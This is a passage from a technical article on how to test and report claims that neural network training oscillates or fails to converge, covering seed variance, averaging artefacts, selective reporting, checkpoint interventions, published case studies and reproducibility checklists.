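$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

Subtracting this from the observed variance gives an estimate of how much the runs differ on the whole population of images the test set came from. After 64 epochs, the standard deviation was 0.15 points on the 10,000 test images but only about 0.03 points on that population. After four epochs, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points and independent errors accounted for 0.22, which leaves √(0.56² − 0.22²), or about 0.52 points, of real differences between networks.

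Differences in test accuracy are thus weak evidence that seeds lead to networks of different quality, especially with a small test set. With 100 images of the same kind, independent errors alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. But Jordan still found large real differences after short training, in unstable training, and when the test data came from a different source than the training data. Higher learning rates also produced them, starting at about the point where average accuracy began to fall. Experiments on oscillation often use short runs and high learning rates, so researchers cannot assume that seeds hardly matter in them.

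### Tiny changes at the start

Changing the seed changes many things at once, so the studies above cannot show how small a difference can change the outcome. To isolate this, *The Butterfly Effect* trains a network up to some step, copies it, changes one copy slightly, and trains both copies with exactly the same batches and no other randomness. It then measures the loss along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the loss rises to a barrier between them, the copies have ended up in different valleys.

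Changing a single weight at the first step of training a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 was enough to produce a barrier. The same tiny changes had much less effect once training was 0.5% complete, and after half of training only very large ones produced a barrier. Matching up the hidden units of the two copies did not remove the barriers, so the copies probably differed in more than the order of their units. A wider, shallower network whose learning rate increased more slowly at the start was more stable, but early changes still mattered.

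Rounding differences between machines may therefore change the outcome, even with a fixed seed. This sensitivity also weakens the case for pairing runs, which means training both versions of a setup with the same seeds and comparing them seed by seed. Pairing adds statistical power only if runs with the same seed are similar in the measured quantity, and a change to the first few updates may remove that similarity. A researcher can check this by computing the correlation between the paired scores.

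In these experiments, neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially, although the name "butterfly effect" suggests chaos, in which small differences do grow that way. Pre-trained networks were generally far more stable than freshly initialised ones, but more pre-training did not always help. On two language tasks, a version of the language model BERT with 2 million pre-training steps was less stable during fine-tuning than versions with 20,000 or 200,000.

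Ly and Gong (2025), in *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility*, make the stronger claim that when basins are riddled, knowing the starting weights more precisely barely improves a prediction of the outcome. The basin of an outcome is the set of all starting weights that lead to it. A basin is riddled if every point in it has other points arbitrarily close by that lead to a different outcome.

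The first experiment used a network with four weights and two tanh units, trained with full batches on eight random data points at a learning rate of 2.5. In most runs, the two units became identical or equal and opposite, or the weights diverged to infinity. Among pairs of networks whose starting weights differed by at most ε, the share with different outcomes was proportional to ε^0.0126. Halving that share requires dividing ε by 2^(1/0.0126), or about 10²⁴.

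Ly and Gong's larger example was an image classifier with 12,036 weights, trained for 30 epochs on handwritten digits, half of which had wrong labels. Here the outcome was the set of hidden units whose weights had shrunk to almost nothing. A grid of starting points led to 1,772 different outcomes. When they flipped the last binary digit of one starting weight at a time, about 61% of the runs reached the same outcome and the rest reached other outcomes. This happened even on processors that repeat every calculation exactly, so rounding errors that vary from run to run were not the cause.

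The case for true riddling is strongest in the four-weight network, where Ly and Gong checked the mathematical conditions numerically. But even there, the run they used to illustrate the chaotic motion left it after about 94,000 steps and diverged, so that motion may have been a very long transient. For the classifier, they looked at outcomes after 30 epochs and expect some to change with more training. And no computer experiment can test arbitrarily small distances. The measurements establish extreme sensitivity in these setups. Ly and Gong suggest that ordinary networks have it too, but that is less clear.

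This kind of sensitivity doesn't always affect the quantity a claim is about. Excluding runs whose weights all collapsed towards zero, the classifiers averaged 97.6% test accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, regardless of which units had vanished. An unpredictable outcome can also have a stable frequency, as with coin flips. If nobody can predict which runs will oscillate, researchers can only find out how common oscillation is by doing many runs and counting those that oscillate.

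### How an average can erase a cycle

Researchers usually plot the average of several runs with a shaded band around it. For oscillations, this can remove the very thing they are looking for. Suppose that the three invented runs have identical, perfectly regular cycles of 1,700 steps, each starting a third of a cycle after the one before. At every step,

$$\cos\theta+\cos(\theta+120^\circ)+\cos(\theta+240^\circ)=0$$

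so the average curve is completely flat.

When runs start at random points in the cycle, averaging cancels the oscillation only partly. The average cycle is typically 1/√n as high as an individual one, or 32% for ten runs. A shaded band showing the standard deviation does not reveal the cancelled oscillation. With many such runs, the standard deviation stays constant at about 71% of the height of a swing above its centre line, so readers would see a flat line in a band of constant width, as they would with steady noise.

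Averaging can also turn a permanent cycle into one that seems to die out. Suppose that many runs start in step with a cycle of about 100 steps, but their frequencies differ with a standard deviation of 5%. They gradually drift apart. If the frequencies follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, in radians per step, the average cycle shrinks by a factor of

$$e^{-s^2t^2/2}$$

by step t. Here s is 0.00314, so less than 1% of the average cycle remains after 1,000 steps, although every run is still swinging at full height. The average would support a claim of convergence that is false for every single run.

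A plot of the highest and lowest values at each step has a similar weakness. Picard plotted this range for the 500 longer runs, and it stopped narrowing once average accuracy had levelled off. Each run could have settled at its own level, or individual runs could still have been moving up and down within the range, and readers would need the separate curves to tell which.

Every run should appear in the plot, for example as a thin line or in its own small panel. For dozens of runs, a grid with one row per run and colour showing the loss works well. If the report needs a summary, the researcher can calculate a periodogram for each run and average them. Periodograms do not record when a cycle peaks, so cycles that are out of step do not cancel in the average.

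Separate curves also show whether the runs peak at the same steps. If they do, the cause may be something the runs share, such as a learning-rate schedule or a fixed data order. Averaging preserves these shared peaks and can make them look more convincing than cycles that arise separately in each run.

### Missing runs and searched settings

The calculations so far assume that readers see every run. Suppose a pattern occurs in 20% of runs. A researcher who trains 15 networks has a 60% chance of getting at least three with the pattern. If the report shows only three of those runs, readers will calculate a lower limit of 37%, almost twice the true share.

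Henderson and colleagues list the number of runs behind the results of seven reinforcement-learning papers, two of which openly averaged only their best runs, from the top two to the top five. Selection can also be unintentional. Picard points out that every small change to a model during development amounts to trying another seed, so ordinary tuning is partly a search for a lucky seed.

False alarms also add up across settings, as they did across the 24 waves in the periodogram test. If a researcher tests 20 independent settings, none of which has a real cycle, and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

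The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 here. It works only if the researcher counts every test, including those that used other measured quantities, smoothing methods or parts of the curve.

Readers can judge the result only if they know what the researcher tried. For the runs, the report should give:

- how many the researcher started, and how many finished, crashed, diverged or stopped early;
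- how the researcher chose the seeds, for example by using 0 to 9 in order;
- which runs are missing from the plots and counts, for what reason, and whether the researcher set that rule before seeing the curves.

The paper should also list every setting tried, the number of runs at each, and how the researcher chose the reported setting. The list should include crashed and diverged runs, because unstable training may fail more often and omitting those runs can make a setup look more stable than it is.

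Searching for an interesting setting is a sensible way to begin, but using the same runs to find a pattern and to measure how common it is can overstate its frequency. Suppose a researcher trains three networks at each of 20 learning rates, and every run has a 50% chance of having humps. The chance that all three runs have humps is 12.5% at any one learning rate, but 93% for at least one of the 20. That learning rate will look special even though humps are equally likely at the others.

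The researcher can correct this with new runs on fresh seeds. Before training them, the researcher fixes the setting, the definition of the pattern, the horizon and the number of runs, and then counts all of the new runs and no others. In the example, about five of ten new runs at the selected learning rate would show humps on average, which would reveal the error. In the earlier case of 20 settings without any real cycle, a false alarm in the search would also have to pass a new test with a 5% false-alarm rate. This lowers the chance of reporting a cycle from 64% to about 3%, provided that the researcher retests only one setting. Jordan's comparison of two halves of a test set works the same way, using one half to pick out the lucky networks and the other to check them.

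Suppose the invented researcher now trains ten new networks at the original learning rate, and eight of them show humps under a definition the researcher wrote down beforehand. The lower limit is then 49%, so the researcher can report that humps probably occur in at least about half of such runs. But the new runs use the same code and data, so if a bug in the logging script caused the original humps, it would cause them again.

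## Showing the cause by intervention, with two published cases

Eight of the ten new runs in the invented experiment had humps, which gives a rough idea of how common the humps are. Even with a hundred more seeds, their cause would be unclear, because minibatch noise and a true cycle could each produce humps in most runs. To separate the causes, a researcher has to vary one of them and see how the humps change.

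### Branching from a checkpoint

The researcher saves the complete training state partway through a run and continues from there twice, once unchanged and once with a single change, such as a lower learning rate. Without the unchanged branch, the end of a transient that was about to die out anyway would look like an effect of the change. Each pair of branches counts as one observation, so the researcher needs pairs from several independent runs. Even a tiny change can send two branches along different paths, so the researcher does better to compare the height and spacing of the humps than the loss at each step.

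| Change at the checkpoint | If minibatch noise causes the humps | If the update rule causes them without noise |
|---|---|---|
| New data order, same settings | They move to other steps | They stay in place, unless the dynamics are chaotic |
| Minibatches four times as large | They shrink to about a quarter of their height | They keep about the same height |
| Full batches | They vanish | They continue |
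| Learning rate divided by ten | They become lower and about ten times as long | They stop, lengthen or return later, depending on the mechanism |

Changing the data order is the easiest of these tests to run. In the noisy-weight example from the section on causes, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.02, two branches start from the same value and train on different minibatches. The correlation between them falls to 37% after 250 steps and to 2% after 1,000. If the humps of two branches still line up long after that, the minibatches are not causing them.

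Switching to full batches can introduce an oscillation that the original run did not have, because the sharpness of the full loss often climbs to 2/η (where η is the learning rate) in full-batch training but stays below it in minibatch training. Humps that keep their height and spacing after the switch are therefore better evidence that minibatch noise did not cause the original humps than humps that look different. Testing intermediate batch sizes also helps, since noise should fade gradually as the batches grow.

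The speed of the response to a cut in the learning rate gives evidence about the cause. Suppose the rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01. In a direction with a curvature of 20, the weight alternated at constant size before the cut. Each step now multiplies it by 0.8, so less than 1% of the swing remains after 21 steps. In a direction with a curvature of 0.02, the excess variance from the noise takes about 2,500 steps to shrink by a factor of e. A fast response does not prove that there was a cycle, because noise in steep directions also settles quickly. The researcher also has to keep monitoring the run after the swings shrink, because swings at the edge of stability can come back.

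A lower average loss after cutting the learning rate is little evidence of the cause. In their study of stationary points, Zhang and colleagues prove that, for smooth networks, if the expected loss has stopped changing but the gradient has not vanished, a small enough learning rate lowers the expected loss at the next step. This holds whether noise or a cycle keeps the gradient from vanishing.

Changing the optimiser usually changes several things at once. Suppose a run uses Polyak momentum of 0.9 at a learning rate of 0.01. In directions where the gradient changes slowly, its steps are ten times as long as those of plain gradient descent. To match that speed, plain gradient descent needs a learning rate of 0.1, which lowers the stability threshold from 380 to 20. If plain gradient descent keeps the rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200, but training is about ten times slower and may end before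 any humps appear. Running both versions is worthwhile because it shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of learning rate.

If a pattern stops when the researcher removes one component, that component was necessary in that setup, though perhaps only in combination with others. It may also have acted differently than the researcher supposed. A sharper test is to keep the component and hold constant the quantity through which it is supposed to act.

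### Case one: batch normalisation with weight decay

Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021) ran such a test in *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization and Weight Decay*. They trained image classifiers at a constant learning rate for 1,000 epochs and found that training repeatedly broke down and recovered. They attributed this to two common components, weight decay and batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's inputs to a standard mean and spread within every minibatch.

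Because of this rescaling, doubling all the weights that feed into a normalised unit leaves its output unchanged. The loss depends only on the direction of these weights and not on their length, or norm, r. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the weights. It also halves when the weights double, so its length is g/r, where g is the gradient norm at the same direction with the weights rescaled to length 1. Weight decay with coefficient κ multiplies the weights by 1 − ηκ, and the gradient step adds a perpendicular piece of length ηg/r. By Pythagoras,

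$$r_{t+1}^2 = (1-\eta\kappa)^2\, r_t^2 + \frac{\eta^2 g_t^2}{r_t^2}$$

The first term shrinks the norm and the second increases it. The direction of the weights turns by about ηg/r² per step, so η/r² acts as an effective learning rate. It rises when the norm falls, even if η stays constant.

A period has three phases:

1. The network fits the data, so the gradients are small and weight decay dominates. The norm shrinks and the effective learning rate rises.
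2. The steps become too long for the curvature of the loss. The gradients start to grow, but weight decay still has the larger effect on the norm.
3. The gradient term takes over. The loss jumps, the norm rises quickly, and the effective learning rate falls until training is stable again.

The effective learning rate grows slowly. For example, with a learning rate of 0.01, a decay coefficient of 0.001 and negligible gradients, it takes about 115,000 steps to grow tenfold. With minibatches of 128, an epoch on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 takes 391 steps, so this is nearly 300 epochs. A 1,000-epoch run is long enough for several such increases, while a 200-epoch run might end during the first.

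#### The test with a fixed norm

When Lobacheva and colleagues then kept the weight norm fixed during training, which also fixed the effective learning rate, the cycle disappeared. This test is more informative than switching off weight decay. Without weight decay the norm can only grow, so the effective learning rate would gradually fall, which could stabilize training whatever had caused the breakdowns.

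Fixing the norm at a large value could have the same calming effect, so the level at which it is fixed matters. Kodryan, Lobacheva and colleagues (2022) varied that level in *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes* by training at a range of fixed effective learning rates. Depending on the rate, training converged, stayed in what they call a chaotic equilibrium, or diverged. None of these regimes shows the slow alternation between fitting the data and breaking down. This is consistent with the proposed mechanism, in which the changing norm moves a network back and forth between regimes.

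Lobacheva and colleagues also repeated the experiment with full-batch gradient descent and still found the cycle, so minibatch noise is not necessary for it. They extended the experiments to Adam and other kinds of normalisation.

#### Learning rate and weight decay

Lobacheva and colleagues found that, in networks whose weights were all scale-invariant, the cycle depended mainly on the product of the learning rate and the weight decay coefficient. Runs with the same product had similar period frequencies, lowest training losses and test errors, and ranges of the effective learning rate. They differed in weight norm and in the length of the warm-up before the periods became regular.

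A change of scale explains this. Multiplying the initial weights by c and the learning rate by c², and dividing the decay coefficient by c², makes the weights c times longer at every step but leaves their direction unchanged, so the network makes the same predictions throughout. With ten times the learning rate and a tenth of the weight decay, c is √10, or about 3.2. Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, proves an exact version of this correspondence for minibatch training, including with momentum. Researchers who change the two settings rarely rescale the initial weights to match, so the weight norm first has to move to its new range, which accounts for the different warm-ups.

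At a fixed decay coefficient, a lower learning rate should therefore lengthen the cycle. Lowering the rate partway through training stops the breakdowns only until the norm has shrunk enough for them to resume.

#### Equilibrium or instability

Before this work, researchers held two opposing views of training with normalisation and weight decay. On the equilibrium view, the norm settles where the two terms of the equation balance. For small ηκ, this happens at

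$$r^4 \approx \frac{\eta g^2}{2\kappa}$$

If g is constant, the balance is stable, because a small deviation in r² shrinks to about 1 − 4ηκ of its size at each step. On the instability view, weight decay keeps shrinking the norm until the steps are too long and training breaks down.

The two views make different assumptions about g. It stays roughly constant if noise or unfitted examples sustain it, but it collapses when the network fits its data and grows sharply when training breaks down. Lobacheva and colleagues treat their cycle as a generalisation of both views, in which instability keeps returning while the norm and the effective learning rate stay within bounds. Later work on the equilibrium view includes *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023), which studies how the norm can converge to a value at which the weights turn at a steady rate. The paper distinguishes this from earlier work that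 described the effective learning rate without such a limit.

Lobacheva and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the cycle because of short training and the usual learning-rate schedules. If a CIFAR-10 run with a weight decay coefficient of 0.0005 lowers its learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01, its effective learning rate immediately falls tenfold. Weight decay would need about 590 epochs to restore the effective learning rate, even with no gradients slowing the recovery, and a typical run ends or lowers its learning rate again long before then.

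#### Which claims the evidence supports

The evidence that the cycle exists is very strong, since it occurred in documented runs, persisted with full batches and disappeared when the norm was held fixed. There is little basis for claiming how often it occurs, because the paper and its appendices give no seed count or error bars and mention only one additional, independently trained network for comparison. The cycle appeared under many settings, so it is unlikely to be the result of a freak run, but we don't know what share of new seeds would show it at any one setting.

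Part of the asymptotic claim has a short proof. In a fully scale-invariant network, the gradient step and the weight-decay step are perpendicular, so they cannot cancel, and every update has a length of at least ηκr. At a constant learning rate, the weights therefore cannot converge to any point except zero, with or without minibatches. Batch normalisation adds a small constant to avoid division by zero, which breaks the invariance when the weights are very small. The proof leaves open whether the cycle continues forever or gives way to irregular motion or a steady norm.

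Later work shows that normalisation and weight decay are not enough to produce the cycle. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics...*, trained a very narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights on CIFAR-10 for a million steps, about 2,560 epochs. The norm settled, and its level closely followed the balance formula except at large learning rates and decay coefficients. They chose a narrow network partly to avoid overparameterisation, which changes how the minibatch gradients behave late in training at small learning rates. A network that cannot fit every example keeps a substantial g, and a steady g makes the balance stable, so the network's capacity to fit its data probably matters too.

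Itin also shows that the norm can be in balance while the weights keep circulating in a preferred direction, much as runners spread evenly around a track keep moving while the view from above stays the same. In CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, Itin found a related sign of imbalance over finite stretches of training, because the movement of the weights was statistically different forwards and backwards in time. This difference does not necessarily mean that the weights follow a cycle.

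*Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) reports evidence for the mechanism itself in a language model with 120 million weights, whose gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of training. Under plain SGD, the balance formula implies that the ratio of the gradient norm to the weight norm is about √(2κ/η), so the ratio doubles when a schedule cuts the learning rate to a quarter. Defazio traced the rise to this interaction of weight decay, normalisation and the schedule, and removed it by changing the weight decay. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) reports that the gradient norm more than doubled over a run with a weight decay of 0.05 and was more stable with 0.002. Defazio's correction is the same type of test as fixing the norm, at a much larger scale, although neither paper's result is a cycle.

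### Case two: losses that settle while gradients do not

Lobacheva and colleagues changed the quantity they believed to be the cause. Zhang and colleagues instead tried to rule out other explanations for an observation that was hard to reconcile with standard theory.

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-101, a large image classifier, on ImageNet, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten every 30 epochs. The training loss levelled off between these cuts. The norm of the full gradient stayed roughly the same, although under standard theory it should approach zero. The noise in the minibatch gradients grew. They then tested four possible explanations.

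#### Step size

They repeated the run with constant learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, for 90 epochs each. The gradient norm did not approach zero in any run, and it was larger at the smaller learning rates.

This rules out the simplest noise model. On the noisy quadratic with curvature λ and noise variance σ², the gradient λx has standard deviation √(ηλσ²/(2 − ηλ)). If λ and σ stayed the same, dividing the learning rate η by 100 would make the gradient about ten times smaller. But the measured noise and sharpness were also larger at smaller learning rates.

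A simple balance shows why this matters. To second order, and ignoring weight decay, a minibatch step changes the expected loss by −η‖∇L‖² + ½η²hG². Here G² is the average squared length of a minibatch gradient, and h is the average curvature along those gradients, with longer gradients counting for more. If the average loss has stopped changing, the two terms must cancel on average:

$$\|\nabla L\|^2 \approx \tfrac12\,\eta\, h\, G^2$$

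Zhang and colleagues derive this relation without the factor of ½ and call their argument heuristic and somewhat speculative. If h rises as fast as the learning rate η falls, as it roughly does at the edge of stability, lowering η does not shrink the gradient. The gradient can vanish only if the minibatch gradients also vanish or h becomes zero.

Batch normalisation may explain part of the increase. The balance formula from case one implies that a learning rate ten times smaller divides the norm of the normalised weights by about 1.8 and, if their direction is unchanged, multiplies the gradient norm by the same factor. Multiplying the gradient norm by the weight norm would remove this effect and make the runs easier to compare.

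#### Horizon

The losses at the smaller learning rates were still falling after 90 epochs, so Zhang and colleagues extended the run at 0.01 to 300 epochs. The gradient norm did not decrease. If the norm kept at least 90% of its value over the extra 210 epochs, any exponential decay would have a time constant of about 2,000 epochs or more. Slow convergence is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the observation is still censored because the run ended at 300 epochs.

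#### Kinks in the loss

ResNet-101 uses ReLU units, whose kinks could also keep the gradient from vanishing. To check this, Zhang and colleagues trained Transformer-XL, a language model, on the WT103 text data set for about 200,000 steps. They used a cosine learning rate schedule starting at 0.00025 and constant learning rates of 0.00005, 0.0001 and 0.00025, and found the same pattern.

Their Transformer-XL experiment shows that the pattern is not specific to image networks, but it does not exclude kinks as the cause. They describe the model as differentiable and conclude that kinks are not responsible, but the official code they followed uses ReLU in the feed-forward layers. Replacing ReLU with a smooth unit in the same network would test this directly. Itin later compared ReLU with Softplus, a smooth alternative, and found that crossing the kinks does add to the curvature along training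 steps. Those experiments were about fluctuations, though, and did not test whether the gradient vanishes.

#### Estimation error

Calculating the full gradient on ImageNet is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues estimated it from a random sample. This makes the norm look too large. With m examples, the expected squared norm of the estimate is

$$\|\nabla L\|^2 + \frac{s^2}{m}$$

where s² is the variance of the gradient between examples. They checked the size of the error by increasing the sample. The estimated norm fell from 2.68 to 0.70, and the last three values were 0.72, 0.71 and 0.70. Extrapolating with the formula gives about 0.69 for the whole training set. For the main ImageNet measurements they used samples of about 160,000 images, like the largest one in this check, so estimation error cannot explain the result.

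Weight decay does not explain the gradient norm of 0.7 either. Training with weight decay minimises the loss plus a penalty. At a stationary point of that sum, the gradient of the loss alone has a norm equal to the weight decay coefficient κ times the weight norm, so it is not zero. With the usual ImageNet coefficient of 0.0001, a gradient norm of 0.7 would require a weight norm of 7,000. ResNet-101 has about 44.5 million weights, so their typical size would have to be about 1, which is far larger than normal.

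#### What remains unexplained, and the CIFAR-10 run

After these tests, the cause could still be minibatch noise, the edge of stability, or both. A full-batch run, perhaps on a subset of ImageNet, would help separate them. A gradient norm that stays above zero shows that the gradient is still changing the weights, but not that they oscillate.

The exception was the CIFAR-10 run mentioned in the first section, in which Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller ResNet for 200 epochs. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The training loss and the gradient norm both went to zero, as expected of a network that fits every example.

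Even in this run, the gradient might not have stayed near zero if training had continued. The learning rate was 0.001 for the last 50 epochs. With a decay coefficient of 0.0005, weight decay shrinks r² by only about 2% in that time, so the effective learning rate barely rises. If the mechanism of case one applies, the network could have become unstable much later. The run shows that the gradient can vanish within 200 epochs, but it gives little evidence about what happens over 2,000.

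The ImageNet and Transformer-XL experiments are solid evidence that the loss can level off within the training horizon without the gradient norm vanishing. Zhang and colleagues report only one experiment per setting, so their results don't show how often this happens. The asymptotic claim in their title depends more on the balance relation than on the 300 epochs of training, and it holds only if noise and curvature persist. The CIFAR-10 run rules out the claim that this happens in every setup.

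### Invariant measures

Even if the weights don't converge, their distribution may still converge. An invariant measure is a distribution of weights that one more training step leaves unchanged. For example, take a quantity that alternates between 1 and 3, and imagine many copies of it, half at each value. Every copy changes at the next step, but half are still at 1 and half at 3, so the average of any function over the copies, such as the loss, stays the same.

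To connect this to a single run, Zhang and colleagues give equal weight to all the points the run has visited so far. They prove that, under certain conditions, the average change in loss per step over these points approaches zero at least as fast as 1/√n after n steps. The average shrinks because successive changes cancel. If the loss alternates between 1 and 3, the changes are +2 and −2, and their average over n steps is at most 2/n in size. In minibatch training, random variation adds an error of order 1/√n.

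This explains how the average loss can stop improving while the weights move, but it is a weak form of convergence. It requires only that the loss stay bounded, so the alternating loss satisfies it without settling. Most of the proof shows that weight decay keeps the weights in a bounded region.

Without normalisation, that step requires very small initial weights. In a ten-layer network with a decay coefficient of 0.0001 and the theorem's other constants equal to 1, no layer may initially multiply the length of any input by more than about 0.32. Ten such layers could shrink a signal by a factor of 100,000, so practical networks start with larger weights. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may fail in practice. Their version for batch-normalised networks needs only a bound on the scale parameters of the last normalised layer.

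They also state that the results do not show how low the loss is, whether the network generalises or what happens at the last step. Even the time average may have no limit, so a general theorem for continuous updates on a bounded region guarantees only that the distribution of visited points approaches an invariant measure along some subsequence of steps. The theorem is not specific to gradient descent and does not determine which invariant measure a run will approach.

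*What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024) takes up that last problem and gives what it presents as the first description of how the invariant measure of SGD divides its weight among the groups of stationary points of a general, non-convex loss. It also cites a result by Wojtowytsch that is relevant to the CIFAR-10 run. If the minibatch noise vanishes on the set of best solutions, the invariant measure of a continuous-time approximation to SGD concentrates on that set. SGD can therefore come close to ordinary convergence when the network fits all the data.

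#### Generalisation without convergence

Chandramoorthy and colleagues use the same perspective to ask why a network whose weights never settle should do well on new data. Classical stability theory compares the final networks from two training sets that differ in one example. If their losses are nearly the same, the network should generalise. When there is no final network, Chandramoorthy and colleagues compare long-run average losses instead. Their coefficient β is the most that swapping one training example can change the average loss on any example, and they prove that a small β limits the gap between training and test loss.

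The theory assumes that the loss on each example, averaged over time, is the same from almost every starting point. The weights may still follow completely different paths, as in the four VGG16 runs from the first section. In a toy example with one weight, however, runs from different starting points reached different long-run states at small learning rates, while at larger rates the outcome didn't seem to depend on the starting point. Researchers who want to apply the theory to a small network should therefore first compare the time averages of several runs.

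For 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the bound contains a term of about 607β, so β must be well below 0.001 for the bound to be useful for losses of ordinary size. A guarantee would require an upper limit on β, but Chandramoorthy and colleagues could estimate only a lower limit, because the definition of β covers all possible training sets and examples.

Their experiments are therefore indirect. They trained VGG16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 0% to 50% of the labels corrupted, and averaged losses over 1,200 epochs. More corruption raised both the estimated β and the test error. In ResNet-18, test losses with stronger autocorrelation also went with larger gaps between training and test loss, a link they call a heuristic. But they changed the labels, which can affect stability and generalisation separately. To show that stability itself improves generalisation, they would have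 to change stability while keeping the data the same.

The error bars in the β experiment may also be too short. They come from 45 pairs of runs per corruption level, and 45 is the number of pairs that ten runs can form. If only ten runs were used, each run appears in nine pairs, so the 45 differences are far from independent.

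## What a report should contain

A report that compares pairs of runs should state how many networks were trained, since 45 pairs could come from ten networks, each compared with every other, or from ninety, each used once. Checklists for machine-learning papers already cover some of this information, along with error bars, settings and code, but they suit comparisons of final scores better than claims about what happens during training.

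### Existing checklists

NeurIPS started a reproducibility programme in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes its three parts: a policy that encouraged authors to submit code, a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers, and a compulsory checklist. That year, authors marked error bars as "not applicable" for 36% of submissions. Only 9% of submissions were mainly about theory, so more than a quarter of submissions were marked this way despite not being mainly theoretical.

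NeurIPS (2021) took some of the wording for its new paper checklist from this earlier one. In the current version, NeurIPS asks authors to support their main claims with error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. Authors should name the source of variation, such as the initial weights, and state whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. If they tested a method "with a few runs", they should also consider how broadly their claims apply. Code is optional, but every paper must offer some reasonable way to reproduce its results. Authors may answer "no" to a question if they justify the answer.

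NeurIPS asks whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on failed attempts. The answer helps readers assess oscillation claims. If a paper shows three runs and the project used enough compute for 15, readers know to ask about the other 12. Version 2.0 of the older *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* includes an item for the exact number of training and evaluation runs, but the current NeurIPS checklist does not.

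Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) wrote *REFORMS*, a 32-item checklist for research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, such as how predictable children's life outcomes are. They exclude research on training methods from its scope but expect parts of it to be useful there. Unlike Pineau and colleagues' checklist, it requires authors to name the population their claim is about. A report that says only "training oscillates" doesn't name the population, which is all possible seeds of one setup if the claim is about frequency and might be all networks of a certain kind if the claim is general.

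*REFORMS* recommends that researchers report uncertainty estimates such as confidence intervals, explain how they calculated them, and check the assumptions behind any statistical test. For a periodicity test, those assumptions include the noise model. *REFORMS* also recommends that authors state where they do *not* expect their findings to hold. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2024), presenting the published version, argue that authors are in the best position to identify these limits. Zhang and colleagues identified such limits for their conclusion about gradients.

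Krishnamachari's 2026 guide recommends at least ten seeds per configuration, and 30 if the effect is small. Before the experiment, researchers should choose one main measure and write down which runs they will exclude. They should never exclude a run because of its result, and if exclusions noticeably change the main number, they should publish it with and without the exclusions. Krishnamachari also treats the crash rate as a result, which matters for unstable training.

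### What these checklists leave out

A researcher can satisfy the NeurIPS item on error bars with an average curve and a shaded band, even if every run cycles and averaging has cancelled the cycles out. None of the three current documents (the NeurIPS checklist, *REFORMS* and Krishnamachari's guide) lists the logging interval or the run length in cycles as something to report. A run of 5,000 steps can cover 2,500 cycles of a two-step oscillation but only about three of the humps in the invented experiment.

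They also lack a criterion for convergence, and a criterion that sounds strict can still fail. Suppose the invented humps are regular waves, 1,700 steps long and 0.30 high. Near the top of each wave, the loss changes by less than 0.01 for about 200 steps. A rule that declares convergence after three logged values within 0.01 of one another would do so at the top of the first hump. The rule has to cover more steps than the slowest cycle the researcher wants to rule out.

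Krishnamachari advises researchers who claim that two methods perform equally to choose a margin in advance and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. The same approach works for a claim that a loss has stopped changing. For example, the researcher could compare the average loss in steps 30,000 to 40,000 with the average in steps 40,000 to 50,000, and require the confidence interval for the difference to lie between −0.01 and 0.01. A steady oscillation can pass this test because its average stays constant, so the test also needs a limit on the size of the swings within each stretch.

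### What every report should state

Whatever the claim, readers need the following information:

- **The quantity said to oscillate.** The loss on the latest minibatch and the loss on the whole training set can behave very differently.
- **The criterion and its date.** The report should define an oscillation, or convergence, and state whether the researcher fixed the definition before or after seeing the curves.
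- **The horizon, the logging interval and any smoothing.** The horizon should be in steps and in cycles.
- **The optimiser and the schedule.** "Momentum 0.9" is not enough, because Polyak and Nesterov momentum have different stability thresholds. The schedule includes any change in the learning rate or batch size.
- **The numerical precision.** Near a loss of 4,462, as in Kumar's experiment, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.0005 apart, so a log in single precision would hide any smaller movement.
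- **All seeds and all discarded runs.** Each discarded run needs a reason.
- **A separate curve for each run.**
- **The raw logs and the code.** The code should include the script that draws the figures.

Promises to share data later are unreliable. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share data on request, and 93% of those authors did not share it. The logs of a small experiment are small enough to publish with the report. Ten runs of 50,000 steps, with one double-precision loss per step, fill about 4 MB, and NeurIPS (2026) accepts up to 100 MB of code and data with a submission.

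### A minimum for each kind of claim

The table combines the existing checklists with the tests from the earlier sections. It is a proposal that no conference or journal has adopted. The figures of ten runs and five cycles are rules of thumb.

| Claim | Runs | Horizon | Measurement | Interventions | Material to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | One, plus a count of all runs tried | About five cycles | Every step during several short stretches; a test against autocorrelated noise | None for a full-batch run; otherwise full batches or new data orders from a checkpoint | Code, settings, seed, checkpoint, raw log |
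| Frequency | At least ten on fresh seeds; 59 without an exception to claim "at least 95%" | The same for every run, fixed in advance | One written rule, applied to each run separately | As for existence, in several runs; at least five runs per condition to compare settings | As above, plus the outcome for every seed, including crashes |
| Asymptotic | One, if its state repeats exactly; none for a proof | Until the exact repeat | The complete training state, bit for bit | None can replace the repeat or the proof | As above, plus the matching states, or the proof and its assumptions |
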